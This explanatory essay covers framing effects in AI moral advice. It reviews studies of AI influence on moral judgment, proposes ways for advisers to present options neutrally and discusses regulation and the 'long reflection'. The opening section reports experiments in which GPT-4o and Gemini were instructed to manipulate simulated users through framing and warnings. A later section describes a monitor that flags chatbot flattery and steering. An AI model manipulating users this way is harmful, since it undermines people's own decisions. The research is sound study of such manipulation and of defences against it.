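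In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to mislead simulated users into decisions that contradicted the users' own goals, and examined the plans the models wrote. They found keywords that they associated with framing in 79.35% of the plans. This count is very loose, because the keywords included "risk", "opportunity" and "perspective", which could appear in almost any plan. But one plan explicitly included emphasizing gains or losses "even if the underlying outcomes are the same", which is close to the definition of an equivalence frame.

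One of the eight scenarios was a moral choice about whether to report unethical behavior at work. In Pi and colleagues' example, the agent warned a motor racing fan who was inclined to report it that he could become known as a troublemaker and lose his job. It then recommended a milder course, which it called "a calculated pit stop instead of a head-on collision". The metaphor is a frame, but the warning about his job is an argument, and a relevant one if the risk is real. Even if the user had changed his mind, we could not tell from the transcript which of the two had persuaded him.

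Simulated users accepted the agents' recommendations 36% of the time when the agents planned ahead and had an extra turn to respond, compared with 6% when the agents did not plan. Language models also played the users, so these figures measure how one model responds to another. As the tunnel problem showed, a model playing a person can be far more sensitive to wording than people are.

### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

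The best-known experiment on AI moral advice, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), used a chatbot with no hidden goal. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it in several ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

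Researchers recruited 1,851 Americans, each of whom read one of six answers from ChatGPT and then judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Half the texts named ChatGPT as the source, and half attributed the same answer to a "moral advisor". In both dilemmas, and with both sources, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favor of it than after reading advice against it. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

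The analysis covers only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both the source and the content of the advice. Krügel and colleagues preregistered this rule, but it may have exaggerated the effect. People who disagree with advice may be more likely to misremember it, so the rule may have excluded people who resisted it.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. The advice may really have left most of them unmoved, but comparing the groups gives better evidence that they underestimated its influence. The researchers used people's answers to infer what each person thought they would have judged without advice. People who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely than the other group to think they would have approved of it anyway. If people could correctly discount the advice, these hypothetical judgments would have been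 about the same in both groups. Participants also believed that others were easier to influence, as only 67% thought other people would have judged the same way without advice.

This experiment tested moral judgment directly, but not framing. The advice included reasons for its recommendation, and those reasons may have convinced the readers who changed sides. ChatGPT's contradictory answers are not clear evidence of framing either, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked GPT-4o the same question about the switch 1,000 times. The answer was yes in 41.5% of cases and no in 30.7%, and most of the other responses avoided a clear answer.

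OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, answered yes 99.2% of the time. It also recommended pushing the man off the footbridge in 40.1% of cases, which GPT-4o never did. Both models date from 2024, and Pfeffer and colleagues used only one wording for each dilemma. Still, the comparison suggests that a consistent chatbot can have a more uniform influence, because it pushes all its users the same way. Conflicting advice from an inconsistent chatbot may partly cancel out across a population.

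Later experiments have also found that chatbots can change moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their verdict on a trolley dilemma after reading a model's counterargument. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found lasting shifts after conversations with chatbots programmed to argue from a moral theory. All three studies, like the experiments on AI fundraising, concern persuasion by argument.

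### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI adviser that rewords a moral choice in an equivalent way while keeping the facts, reasons and recommendation the same. The tunnel problem comes closest, because a chatbot presented a choice about human lives in two equivalent wordings. But the chatbot gave no advice, used wording that researchers had written and asked people which plan they would choose, not which was right. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice with military cadets, kept the content of the recommendations fixed and recommends that future studies vary their framing and tone, among other things.

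For now, the claim that AI advisers change people's moral choices through wording alone is an inference from separate findings. Models sometimes alter the tone of what they summarize, and people respond differently to some equivalent wordings, including in at least one case where a chatbot presented them. The effect could be larger or smaller in a real conversation. A chatbot that says "saved" in every reply for half an hour might influence people more than a single sentence on a questionnaire. But a user might weaken the effect by asking how many people will die, since the answer would complete the description of the sure program, and completing it removed the framing effect in Kühberger's experiments.

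A direct test could have the same chatbot discuss the same medical decision with two groups, describing the outcomes as survivors to one and as deaths to the other. The chatbot would make no recommendation, and participants would then say which option was morally right. Two more groups would read the two wordings as plain text, to show whether conversation changes the framing effect. Detecting a ten-point difference between the framing effects of the chatbot and the plain text would require about 1,050 people per group. The researchers would also have to check the transcripts, because a chatbot told to change only its wording might introduce new arguments.

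## How an AI adviser can present moral options with less framing

Anyone describing a choice has to pick words, put one option first and start from some baseline. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* points out that even a bland description implies a reference point. An AI adviser therefore cannot remove framing altogether, but it can make a person's answer depend less on the wording.

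Developers could have the adviser use a single neutral wording, show several wordings side by side, or let the user choose the frame. A neutral wording is quick to read, but somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and the two sides of a dispute may each reject the other's candidate. Several wordings let users see whether their answer changes with the description, but they take longer to read, and the one read first may still influence the answer. Letting users choose the frame respects how they see the problem, but users who have half made up their minds will pick the description that suits them, then hear it repeated by an adviser that seems impartial.

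An AI adviser can combine these aims. For most questions, it is sensible to start with a complete, plain description and add a second wording when the stakes are high. The user's own description is most useful for comparison with the others.

### Stating both halves of an outcome

The simplest remedy is to replace "200 will be saved" with a sentence that also says what happens to the other 400 people. Kühberger and others found that this removed the framing effect, but most of the early experiments had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compared 81 pairs of descriptions and found that a considerable effect remained.

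DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. Each person chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios, which put people, animals, crops or money at risk. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble:

| What the description included | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap |
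|---|---|---|---|
| The usual version: half of the sure option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both halves of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Half of the sure option and only the gamble's zero outcome | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |

Stating both halves cut the framing effect from a Cohen's d of about 0.59 to 0.26. These figures pool moral and financial choices, so the remedy might work better or worse when only lives are at stake. An adviser can also sway choices with true statements. In the last row, DeKay kept the word "saved" and moved the share of people choosing the gamble from 11% to 62% by changing which halves he left out.

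Each complete description still used the same verb for both outcomes. One group read that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not be saved, and the other read that 200 would not die and 400 would die. DeKay's best explanation for the remaining gap is that "400 will not be saved" sounds milder than "nobody will be saved". If so, "200 will live and 400 will die" should narrow the gap, because it uses a different plain word for each outcome, but DeKay did not test that version.

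Zhou and colleagues suggest the opposite remedy, deleting part of the gamble's description as an easy nudge that eliminates the framing effect. The two groups then agree because both are told less, so an adviser meant to support informed choices should not use it.

Changing the format or training the reader can also help. Garcia-Retamero (2013) reports that showing risks visually instead of in numbers reduced framing effects among experienced professionals. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, a study from Argentina, found that lessons in probability and sampling partly reduced several framing effects. Attribute framing, such as giving a survival rate instead of a mortality rate, was among the hardest to eliminate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues,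 2025) pooled 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants and found modest benefits. Most chatbot users will not have had such training.

Completeness is harder to achieve when a chatbot summarizes a long document. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making summaries more faithful and report that targeted methods can work. One splits the document into three parts and gives each about a third of the summary. Another makes the model less likely to choose negative words, which could make the summary less faithful when the document's writer has good reason to be angry.

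### Showing both wordings

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton students the disease problem twice, once in each wording, about 50 minutes apart. Seventy-two percent chose the same program both times, and three-quarters of the rest switched in the direction expected from the framing.

Most students answered the two versions consistently, but their first answers showed the usual framing effect. Among students who saw "saved" first, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who saw "die" first. Many of the consistent students were therefore repeating an answer that the first wording had helped to produce. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were more consistent than the others (79% against 65%), but the first wording swayed them just as much. An adviser should show both wordings before asking for any answer, and vary which one comes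 first.

Comparing different cases is a more powerful tool. *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality* (2011) recommends evaluating options together to keep emotional reactions in check, and people become more consistent when they see equivalent cases on one screen. But comparison also has a bigger side effect. Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that it can change which moral principle people favor.

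Their experiment had 300 participants. In one group, 75.5% diverted a runaway boxcar onto a side track, killing one worker to save three. In another, 41% opened a trapdoor to drop a man in front of the boxcar, killing him to save five. A third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to use only one switch. In that group, 45% dropped the man, 18.1% diverted the boxcar and 37.2% did nothing.

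Some of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% occurs simply because a person who accepts both acts will prefer to save five. Barak-Corren and Bazerman also think that people who compare cases turn to principles they can easily put into words, such as "save the most lives" or "do no harm". The principle that favors diverting the boxcar, which many philosophers accept, is that using a death as a means is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. This is harder to put into words, so an adviser that teaches by comparison may favor moral theories that are easy to state. The risk is smaller when the adviser compares two wordings of the same option.

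### Reasons, opposites and first answers

A chatbot could ask people to explain their choice, which might help them notice the frame. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this in another experiment. They gave 365 students up to seven framing problems and had half of them write down their reasons. Two of the problems were about fairness, in pay and in taxes. The wording affected answers to all seven, and writing reasons did not reliably weaken the effect in any of them. In a choice between surgery and radiation, the effect was significant only among students who gave reasons.

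In one experiment, people had to think about the disease problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and a gap of 18 percentage points between the two framings remained. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* cites one explanation for such failures, which is that justifying a choice helps only people who already know the best strategy for making it. Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed best strategy, so a person asked for reasons may just defend whatever the frame suggested.

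Considering the opposite means deliberately looking for evidence against one's first answer. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends it to doctors, and reports that thinking of other diagnoses before settling on one has shown promise against anchoring. Doctors can eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but people can seldom check a moral verdict this way. In the closest test for framing, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, similar instructions did not help the academics who took part.

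Asking users for their own view before the chatbot gives its advice has worked better, though mostly outside ethics. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites experiments in which interruptions such as this reduced reliance on an AI's wrong answers more than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three interventions meant to interrupt automatic acceptance did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations. People may also stick to their first answer, as the students who saw both wordings seem to have done. The chatbot should ask for a tentative view and invite the user to revise it.

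### Warnings during the conversation

AI Watchdog is a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation. It appears beside the chat window as a cartoon dog that barks when a separate language model detects one of five patterns: flattery, favoritism toward a brand, claims to have had human experiences, attempts to slip in topics the user didn't ask about, and harmful suggestions.

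In a preregistered experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to use these patterns in 10 of its 28 turns. The table gives the average share of its steered suggestions that people followed, with 30 people in each group:

| Protection | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
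| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no protection. The reduction of 18 percentage points is large (d of about 0.95), but the groups were so small that it could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 points. Requiring a reply did not significantly help, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it made the warning worse, because the two live-warning groups did not differ significantly from each other.

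The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one, and no group flagged significantly more than the others. The barking may have made people warier of everything the chatbot suggested, as it also went off in about 4 of the 18 turns meant to be innocent. Comparing people's choices after innocent turns would help test this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to repeated warnings, so the effect might fade over months of use.

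One of the patterns in the experiment was close to an emphasis frame, although nobody faced a moral decision. The chatbot described its favored hotel in two or three warm sentences and the other in one plain sentence, even though the favored hotel cost more and had lower ratings. Half the unprotected group chose the favored hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. None of the five categories covers equivalent wordings, so "200 people will be saved" would give no grounds for a warning.

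### One question worked through

Suppose a man asks a chatbot, "Should I put my mother in a home, or let her go on risking her life in that house?" His mother has early dementia and wants to stay where she is. The procedure below combines the more promising remedies, though no experiment appears to have tested them together.

Before describing the options, the chatbot asks the man what he knows and whether he is leaning toward his mother living at home or in a care home. It then lists the facts. Her doctor estimates that 30 of every 100 people in her condition have a serious fall within a year if they live at home, and 20 of every 100 if they live in a care home. She has said clearly that she wants to stay at home. A paid helper visits every day, under a contract that ends next month. The chatbot should also list missing information, such as how often the family could visit the care home.

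An AI adviser can write mirrored versions of a comparison and then combine them. For a choice between living at home and moving to a care home, one version gives the number of people out of 100 who have a serious fall, which is 30 at home and 20 in care. The other gives the number who do not, which is 70 at home and 80 in care. The two versions are equivalent, but the first can make the difference look larger, because 30 is 50% more than 20 while 70 is only 12.5% less than 80. The complete version reads, "At home, 30 of 100 people have a serious fall and 70 do not. In the care home, 20 do and 80 do not."

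**The chatbot can remove labels that contain a verdict.** "Put her in a home" suggests getting rid of her, and "risking her life" suggests that staying is reckless. The chatbot can instead write "move her to the care home, although she wants to stay" and "arrange for her to stay in her house". If the man feels that moving her would be abandonment, the chatbot should keep that worry. It can ask what he means by the word, perhaps that she would be lonely, and add that to the list.

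**Varying the default.** Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his mother out of her house. She will stay there unless he arranges a move, but her present care will also end next month unless he renews the contract. The chatbot should give him both descriptions, for the same reason that the reversal test asks people to consider change in both directions. It should also vary whether it asks which option he would choose or which he would reject. In an experiment on medication, *Framing the Default* found that 74.9% of people picked the cheaper drug when asked to choose and 58.4% when asked to reject. Preselecting one of the drugs had no clear effect.

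Two versions of the figures and two defaults make four combinations. The system can give the model each combination in a separate conversation, which the man doesn't see, and compare the recommendations. If they differ, the system should give him the considerations on each side and say that it has no stable recommendation. He needs to see only two contrasting versions, and he should see them together.

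If his answer changes with the wording, the chatbot should show him. For example, he may lean toward the care home when he reads about falls, and toward his mother's house when he reads about people who stay safe. The chatbot can then point out that the figures are the same and ask what reason he would give his mother. He might say that preventing 10 falls per 100 people does not justify overriding her wishes, a reason he could defend under either wording. If he still cannot decide, he may see the options as close to equal, and his mother's preference could reasonably settle the matter. The chatbot should not call him irrational, since people sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same.

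This suits decisions that are serious, hard to undo and closely balanced. It would be tedious for a question such as whether to attend a cousin's wedding.

### A live check

A company can also test whether its chatbot's wording sways users as a group. It would show people who ask about such a decision one of two accurate descriptions of it, chosen at random, and then ask which option they lean toward. If 55% would favor an option under one wording and 45% under the other, the company needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

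If a test of 780 people found no significant difference, the wording could still matter. The test would miss a ten-point gap one time in five, and detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,570 people per group. A company that tested 100 questions at the usual significance threshold would also expect about five false alarms, even if wording never affected the answers.

The check can also be misused, because it identifies the wording that pushes people most effectively. Companies should use only versions they would be willing to give everyone, publish the results, and tell users that they compare descriptions. When the check finds a gap, it does not show which wording is better, so the sensible response is to present both or find a fuller description that brings the groups closer together.

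### What the rules and company tests would catch

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting people's decisions in this way is the system's objective or its effect.

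The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's freedom to decide. They state that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

A chatbot that habitually says "200 will be saved" would probably fall outside the Article 5 ban. The statement is true, the listener can work out how many will die, and it would be hard to prove that the wording caused a harmful decision. The ban could more plausibly apply to a company that tested hundreds of phrasings on seriously ill patients and kept the ones that made them refuse effective treatment, even if every sentence were accurate.

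Company rules go further. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits the model from intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and from influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. But it lets Claude choose what to emphasize and frame things compassionately, as long as this does not mislead. A deliberately slanted description would break these rules, but writing "saved" out of habit might not. A kind answer to a frightened family could be allowed or prohibited, depending on whether it misleads them.

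OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, forbids a model to steer users to pursue its own agenda. The 2025 text lists selective emphasis among the forbidden methods. This would cover an adviser that emphasizes survivors to get the family to consent. The rule applies less clearly when the slant comes from training and serves no agenda. Such rules also describe what a company wants from its model, so testing is needed to find out whether the model complies.

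Both companies have published tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic's, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as two essays defending rival parties' health policies. Another model checks whether both answers show the same quality and engagement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. Because the method looks for differences between the two answers, it would detect a passionate essay for one party and a weak one for the other, but not a slant that appeared equally in both.

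OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic worded to range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Graders look for faults such as one-sided coverage and answers that amplify the user's charged language, so the test could catch a chatbot that repeated a user's term "death tax" and amplified its slant. OpenAI estimated from real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias.

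We can't infer much from that low figure about advice to the man with the ailing mother, because his question has no left or right version. To check for slant in such advice, a tester could give a model 100 personal dilemmas with complete figures for both options and ask it to explain each choice to the person deciding. The tester would then count how often the model described one option only by its good outcomes and the other only by its bad ones.

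## Framing in collective moral deliberation

Wording that changes few individual verdicts can still change the outcome of a collective decision. The largest proposed collective decision is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea, and in MacAskill's version AI systems would supply many of the arguments.

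### The long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) places the reflection after humanity reaches existential security and before it acts on its conclusions. Existential security means that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. Ord told Fitch that the reflection could be a voluntary public conversation lasting for centuries. Participants might discuss how to govern settlements on other planets, or whether people should be free to alter their bodies in very different ways. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists other suggested lengths, from thousands to millions of years.

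The main argument for waiting is that people in the past were confident of moral views that now seem appalling. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was committed to ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. If humanity lasts another billion years, that is equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life.

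In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill described AI systems that would do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences. People would keep the final judgment or hand it over very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

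Under this arrangement, people make the final decision but may not control how the options are described. Few people could read the original arguments in a debate of that size, so most would probably rely on summaries, many of them written by AI. MacAskill also expects people to trust AI advisers more over time. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that a handful of companies currently decide how those advisers use their discretion.

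MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines viatopia as a state of society on track for a near-best future. He suggests, among other conditions, that collective deliberation should let better arguments win over time. An equivalence frame can win support without adding any argument, so a debate decided by framing would fail this condition.

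Critics doubt that the long reflection could happen. Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, argues that ordinary choices add up within decades to changes too hard to reverse, so preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government. He adds that people would get used to a static world, and that if a small group could veto ending the reflection, it might continue forever. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asks whether humanity could eliminate existential risks without first making some of the irreversible decisions it was supposed to postpone. Ord guesses that existential security needs only a bare minimum of binding international rules.

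One participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggests that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and rule out only irreversible ones. Another answers that, if cost is no object, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects to relying on future reflection to prevent bad outcomes. If thoughtful people who are willing to change their minds control the future, he argues, they will already have avoided most of the dangers. Similarly, a society careful enough to organize a long reflection would probably check its advisers' wording for framing effects, but one that drifted into depending on its advisers might not. MacAskill himself told the Future of Life Institute that a well-organized reflection was very unlikely, so the second kind of society deserves at least as much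 attention.

### Whether competing frames cancel out

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault's *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) criticizes framing experiments because most of them present each person with only one side, whereas people in a public debate may hear several. In one of their survey experiments, 85% of people favored letting a hate group hold a rally when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations tended to choose the side that fitted their general values.

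The two versions of the rally question are emphasis frames, and each mentions a real reason. Druckman tested equivalence frames, including the disease problem, in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). Some participants read a problem in one wording and then in the opposite wording before answering. Others discussed it in small groups where either everyone had read the same wording or half had read each one. Reading both wordings or discussing the problem in a mixed group greatly reduced the framing effects, often to nothing. The effects persisted more in groups whose members had all read the same wording.

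Competition between frames does not always produce a balanced result. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman varied the strength of frames and how often participants saw them. The participants, adults and students, gave opinions on limiting urban growth and on a rally by an extremist group. For urban growth, a strong argument for limits was that they preserve open space, and a weak one was that compact towns build community. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one twice. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition alters framing effects but does not eliminate them.

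This is reassuring if frames are strong because they give better reasons. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by how persuasive people found an argument, and a frightening claim can be persuasive without being relevant or true.

The effect of opposing frames also depends on their timing. In 2010, Chong and Druckman reported that opposing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the influence of the first had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion they had formed from it. In a debate lasting years, a late opposing frame may therefore dominate or fail, depending on how carefully people thought about the first.

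Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2022) is a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. Because voting is a behavior, framing may change what people tell a researcher more than it changes how they would vote.

### Discussion can weaken or amplify a frame

Conversation reduces framing effects when it introduces a perspective that people have not heard. In 2003, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article that presented campaign finance reform either as a matter of free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Discussion eliminated the framing effect when the group included readers of both articles, but not when everyone had read the same one. Among people who had no discussion, the effect was also gone ten days later.

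Amsalem and Nir (2019) pooled 134 studies of 412,933 citizens and found that talking about politics also increased political knowledge. Knowledge could help people recognize a one-sided description, but in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, philosophers who knew about framing were as susceptible to it as other academics.

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. David Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman reported in 2000 on about 500 mock juries, whose members had judged a personal injury case privately before discussing it. Discussion made juries more severe when their members already favored severe punishment, and more lenient when they favored little punishment. Dollar awards generally rose, and in 27% of juries the award was at least as high as the highest any member had wanted beforehand. A frame could create the initial leaning that discussion then strengthens, although nobody had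 given these jurors a frame.

In a 1987 study by Timothy McGuire, Sara Kiesler and Jane Siegel, groups of three managers chose between investments with possible gains or possible losses. After talking face to face, the groups became more cautious about gains and more willing to take risks over losses, as prospect theory predicts. Groups that talked by computer did not show this pattern. The choices were financial, so the study is weak evidence about moral debates, online or offline.

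A group can amplify a framing effect even if no member persuades another. Suppose people answer the disease problem in groups of five, and each group adopts its majority's choice. If 63% of individuals choose the sure program in one wording and 37% in the other, about 73% and 27% of the groups will choose it. Majority voting thus widens the gap between the wordings by about 20 percentage points.

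Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue before making recommendations, try to prevent one-sided discussion by inviting speakers who disagree. In 2017, Ireland's assembly voted to recommend much wider access to abortion after hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. All its members received the same question and materials, so the result cannot show whether different wording would have changed their votes.

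Organizers can also build a frame into the question. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK asked its members how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Members could disagree about flying or meat, but the question presupposed both the target and its date. Adding more speakers might not expose a premise that they all accepted.

### One adviser and many voters

Suppose a population is evenly split on a moral question, and everyone reads about it from the same AI adviser. The adviser's wording moves support for one side to 55%, the shift implied by McDonald and colleagues' corrected estimate for moral judgments. If n people vote, with n an odd number, and each independently supports that side with probability p, the chance that it wins a majority is:

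P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k supporters from n voters. With 101 voters, the favored side averages 55.6 votes and needs 51. The standard deviation is about five votes, so the side wins about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it averages 551 votes and needs 501, but the standard deviation is only about 16, so it wins 99.9% of the time.

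In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. By the same calculation, if an adviser's choice of words makes each voter slightly more likely to choose one option than the other, the majority is almost certain to choose that option, whether or not it is right.

The table compares this case with others in which the population would also be evenly split without the frame:

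| What people read | Average support | Chance of a majority, 101 voters | Chance of a majority, 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the favorable frame | 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 40% read it, and the rest read a description with no slant | 52% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% read it, and 40% read a rival adviser's opposite frame | 51% | 58% | 74% |
| Everyone reads it, but its effect has halved three times before the vote | 50.6% | 55% | 65% |
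| Each person reads one of two opposite frames, in equal shares | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The framing effects of rival advisers cancel out only if their frames are equally strong and reach equal audiences. As the number of voters grows, a smaller imbalance is enough to decide the result. If each of a million voters independently has a 50.1% chance of supporting an option, that option wins a majority about 98% of the time. A market with two advisers therefore gives limited protection against framing if one has far more users, or if both learned the same phrasing from similar training text.

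The fading of framing effects would help if people read about the question once and voted much later, but an adviser that people consult every day could renew the effect each time. Repeated voting would not help if every round used the same wording, because the wording would bias each vote in the same direction. Changing the frame at random between rounds would work better, although people may repeat their first answer out of consistency, as most of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students did.

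The calculation also assumes that people vote independently once they have read the frame. If 1,010 people were split into 101 groups of ten, and everyone in a group always voted the same way, there would be only 101 independent decisions, and the chance of a majority would fall back to 84%. Discussion could also change average support by introducing the opposite frame or amplifying the first one.

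The most important assumption is that opinion is evenly split. A shift of five points toward one side changes the winner only if that side would otherwise have had between 45% and 50% of the vote. If support on different questions is equally likely to fall anywhere from 30% to 70%, the frame would change the result of about one question in eight. A shared adviser would be unlikely to reverse a strong moral consensus. But over a long reflection it could decide many close questions, and earlier answers might influence later ones.

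Requiring a two-thirds majority before any irreversible step would stop a 55% majority from acting, but framing could then change the outcome on questions where support is close to two-thirds. If 64% of people supported a step without the frame, a vote of 1,001 people would reach the threshold about 4% of the time. The same frame would raise support to about 68% and the chance of approval to 89%. A high threshold also makes Hanson's worry more serious, because a minority could prolong the reflection indefinitely, and an adviser could help that minority by describing every proposal as a loss.

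### A common slant or a missing counter-frame

The argument for a shared adviser is that public debate often omits the second description that removed framing effects in Druckman's experiments. Campaigners seldom give the best description of the other side's position, and Walker found that people distrusted speakers who used their opponents' language. An adviser could give both descriptions at once to people who would otherwise hear only one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends deploying superintelligent advisers widely, in part so that citizens can get advice on keeping power democratically distributed.

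A widely used AI adviser is also easier to inspect than millions of private conversations. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times and correct a slant for every user. But a slant that goes undetected, or that the adviser's owner wants to keep, also reaches every user. MacAskill told Wiblin that he favors AI that helps people reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral view. An adviser built to follow that rule could still describe one option by its benefits and the other by its drawbacks.

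In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported an experiment in AI mediation in which a language model wrote the statements that small groups in Britain considered. The model revised its drafts after members criticised them, then presented the new versions to the groups. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers did not compare different wordings of the same position, so participants may have agreed with the model's text because it found common ground or because its phrasing made a position easier to accept.

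Competition between advisers might expose a slant that users of a single adviser would miss. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* wonders whether people deliberate as well as they do only because of competitive pressure, and whether many would know how to without it. But companies that compete for users may learn to flatter them rather than correct each other's descriptions. A competing adviser is most useful if users see its version of the same question before they vote.

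If an AI adviser gave half its users one frame and half the other, neither frame would skew the overall count, but no one's reasoning would improve. Some people's views would still depend on which description they received. Giving everyone both frames would let them notice the difference and argue about it.
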